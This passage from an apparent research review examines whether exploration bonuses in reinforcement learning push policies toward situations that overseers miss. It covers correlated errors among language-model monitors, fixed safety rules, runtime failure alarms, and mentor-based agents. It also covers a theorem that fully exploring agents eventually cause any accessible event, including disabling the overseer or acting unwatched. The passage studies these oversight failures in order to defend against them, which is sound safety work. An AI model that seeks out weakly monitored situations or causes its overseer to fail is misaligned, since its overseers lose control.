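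The experiment in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) does little to answer this question. In a simulated driving task, the researchers replaced a vision-language model's danger score with RND error, treating novelty as a warning sign. Every run ended with safety costs above the permitted level. But the RND error stayed so small throughout training that it barely affected the policy, and the researchers did not measure whether it was higher when the car was in danger.

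None of these experiments includes an overseer that could miss something. A limited search found no experiment that measures an overseer's miss rate with and without an exploration bonus, so the sign of the covariance in any real system is unknown. Several features of a system could make the covariance zero or negative.

### Independent overseers and fixed rules

If the overseer's blind spots are unrelated to the errors of the bonus's predictor, the covariance is close to zero. This is plausible when the two models have little in common. For example, a small network that learns only from a robot's own camera will make different errors from a large monitor trained on text and images from the internet.

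Independence is harder to achieve when language models fill both roles. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, by the formula used earlier for panels of judges. Part of the correlation comes from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face surprises too, and the paper gives a typical correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 for them.

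*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. This happened more often when the models were more accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of the trend. Using an overseer from another developer should therefore reduce shared errors somewhat, but choosing the most capable one available may undo part of the benefit. Both studies compare models' answers to fixed questions, whereas a prediction-error bonus measures unfamiliarity, so its relation to an overseer's errors could be weaker than the relation between two models' errors.

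A fixed rule doesn't depend on training data, so a program that checks whether a robot arm has crossed a line is as reliable on the first crossing as on the thousandth. *Safe and Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning for Clustered Dynamic Environments* (2023) takes a similar approach, combining an RND bonus with a separate safety module so the agent can look for new situations while the module enforces safety constraints.

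But a rule works only for behaviour its writers anticipated. Within that scope, the miss rate can be close to zero everywhere, which makes the covariance close to zero too, but the rule misses everything outside it. Kezendirane's two-rule program, for instance, had no rule for the new exploit in the later test. A novelty bonus encourages a policy to try things nobody anticipated, so it may lead the policy out of a rule's scope more often than ordinary training would.

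### Bonuses that fade

An exploration bonus that shrinks as the policy gains experience can't push the policy in the same direction indefinitely. Once all situations earn the same bonus, the covariance between bonus and miss rate is zero, whatever the miss rates are.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) shows how to guarantee this kind of limit. Its method rewards increases in a bounded quantity rather than error at every step. One such quantity is the best accuracy that the agent's model has reached so far on a fixed set of test cases. If that accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and later to 90%, the agent receives 0.15 twice. Its total reward from the 60% point onward cannot exceed 0.40, however long it continues. A second term rewards moves towards more novel states and takes the reward back when the agent leaves them. In a small simulation with a noisy television, ordinary curiosity produced a policy that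 settled on watching the television, while the converted version improved exploration and still led to the best policy for the task.

Such a limit protects the final policy more than it protects the training run. During exploration, the policy keeps moving to unfamiliar situations, which the overseer hasn't been trained on either. The bonus for each situation then fades on its own, but the overseer's miss rate there falls only if someone retrains the overseer. Otherwise, the policy leaves behind a growing set of situations that it has trained on and the overseer hasn't, and the task reward may later lead it back to them.

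### Closer scrutiny of unusual behaviour

Developers can also make the covariance negative on purpose by using unfamiliarity to decide what to inspect. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents an alarm that does this for robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. It uses two signals. One is the error of an RND predictor trained on features the policy extracts from its camera images, using only 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The other is how widely the action sequences vary when the policy is sampled many times on the same view. The alarm sounds when both signals stay high over a short period.

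The researchers tested the alarm on five tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel, and caused failures by changing things like block size. They scored it by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it did not flag. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Alarm | Average balanced accuracy over five tasks |
|---|---|
| RND error alone | 0.67 |
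| Scattered actions alone | 0.74 |
| Both required | 0.78 |

RND error alone scored between 0.55, barely better than guessing, and 0.80, depending on the task. Robots often handled unfamiliar views without trouble, so unfamiliarity predicts failure only moderately well. When the alarm required both signals, it caught 91% of failures and did not go off for 65% of successes. When either signal was enough, it caught nearly every failure but did not go off for only 5% of successes.

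Such an alarm is most likely to go off where an RND bonus would be largest. But it improves oversight only if a person or system then inspects the case competently, and an exploration bonus would increase the number of cases. In the worked example, an alarm that flags everything unfamiliar would go off in 10% of situations before training and 60% at $h = 2$, and about two thirds of those would be noise. Reviewers with a fixed amount of time would have to skip many flagged cases, and the miss rate could rise again. Römer and colleagues tested their alarm on finished policies, so their results don't show what happens when a policy trains for novelty while the alarm is on.

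### Exploring enough to be optimal everywhere

The covariance condition concerns where a policy spends its time on average, but another argument concerns what an agent will do at least once if it never stops exploring. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that an agent that explores enough to be optimal in every computable environment eventually makes any given event happen, unless the event becomes inaccessible.

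Their agent lives a single life without resets and may enter traps it can't leave. Its environment can be anything that a computer program could simulate, including random events. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value $V$ of a policy is its expected discounted future reward, on the same scale from 0 to 1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

$$V^*_t - V^{\pi}_t \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1},$$

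where $V^*_t$ is the best value that any policy could achieve from the agent's position at time $t$. An agent in an inescapable trap meets this standard easily, since no policy could do better from there.

The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches 1. An agent can still receive the maximum reward now and then, but not almost all the time for ever. Given this, the agent has to repeat every possible plan without end. Suppose it carries out some plan exactly nine times and then stops, although the opportunity keeps coming back. The contradiction takes three steps:

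1. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the tenth attempt, and then gives the maximum reward for ever. A program could simulate it, so the agent has to become optimal there too.
2. The agent never makes the tenth attempt, so its experience is the same in both environments, and its value stays clearly below 1.
3. In the second environment, a policy that makes the tenth attempt has a value of 1 at every opportunity. The agent's shortfall therefore never disappears, and the agent isn't asymptotically optimal after all.

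Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$. Since the agent keeps trying the plan, the chance that the event still hasn't happened after $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this bound is about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 attempts, and it goes to zero as attempts continue.

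The paper's title refers to the agent's own destruction. Either the agent destroys itself, or it reaches a point after which it has no recurring opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer destroy itself. The term doesn't fit a chess program, which can't destroy itself but hasn't lost any ability. They deliberately leave the definition of destruction open, since the proof works for any event. A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers agents whose shortfall vanishes only on average over time.

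### Why the theorem is about exploration in general

The proof doesn't involve prediction error, a bonus or a second model. One of the agents it covers uses Thompson sampling. This agent picks a possible world at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again. It receives no reward for exploring. Another is Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019). Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Its probability of exploring goes to zero over time, but it never stops exploring for good.

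The theorem covers asymptotically optimal agents, and many curious agents aren't asymptotically optimal. A policy that keeps watching a noisy television isn't, because it misses better rewards elsewhere. A Bayesian agent that decides it has explored enough isn't either. In an example from the 2020 paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until an unknown time and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. Trying the second action at the start is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will ever give a reward is below 1%, and the agent does best by never trying it again.

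The theorem applies to any event, including the overseer ceasing to work or the agent doing something forbidden while nobody is checking. An agent covered by the theorem would eventually cause such an event if the event stayed accessible. But the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and the agent can experiment less and less often. Its average miss rate need not rise, so this danger is different from a steady push towards weak oversight. Practical systems also train for a limited time, often in simulators that developers can reset, and nobody expects them to become optimal in every computable environment.

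In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object to asymptotic optimality as a standard. They describe an agent facing two unexplored actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without outside information, the agent can't tell which is which. If it picks the wrong one, it still counts as asymptotically optimal, because every action is equally bad from then on.

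### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose a less ambitious agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a person or an existing system that people trust. At each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn from letting the mentor act for a while, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs. They prove that the probability of handing over control goes to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

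They tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers, and traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. When Mentee acts for itself, however, it can still walk into a trap while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

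Plaut and colleagues address this by having the agent ask a mentor for help whenever its current state is too far from any state it has learned about. They assume that knowledge carries over between similar states, but less reliably the more they differ. Under this and some standard assumptions, both the number of requests and the total shortfall from the mentor's reward grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step goes to zero, though this can take a very long time. If $n$ numbers describe a state, their bound on the total shortfall after $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With ten numbers, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps.

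*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) makes the agent itself wary of novelty. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward as low as $-L$ is possible, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from an untested scheme and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. The mentor also takes over at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, so the agent can still learn better strategies. The mentor only has to know a safe action, not recognise every dangerous one.

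With mentors of this kind, unfamiliarity leads to more supervision, as a negative covariance requires. So far, the guarantees apply to idealised agents, and Ebtekar and Cohen's agent reasons over too many possible worlds for any computer to run it exactly. They prove that the agent, when acting on its own judgement, won't cause an event that a short program can recognise unless a mentor has caused it before. The proof doesn't cover harms that only a long and complicated program could recognise.
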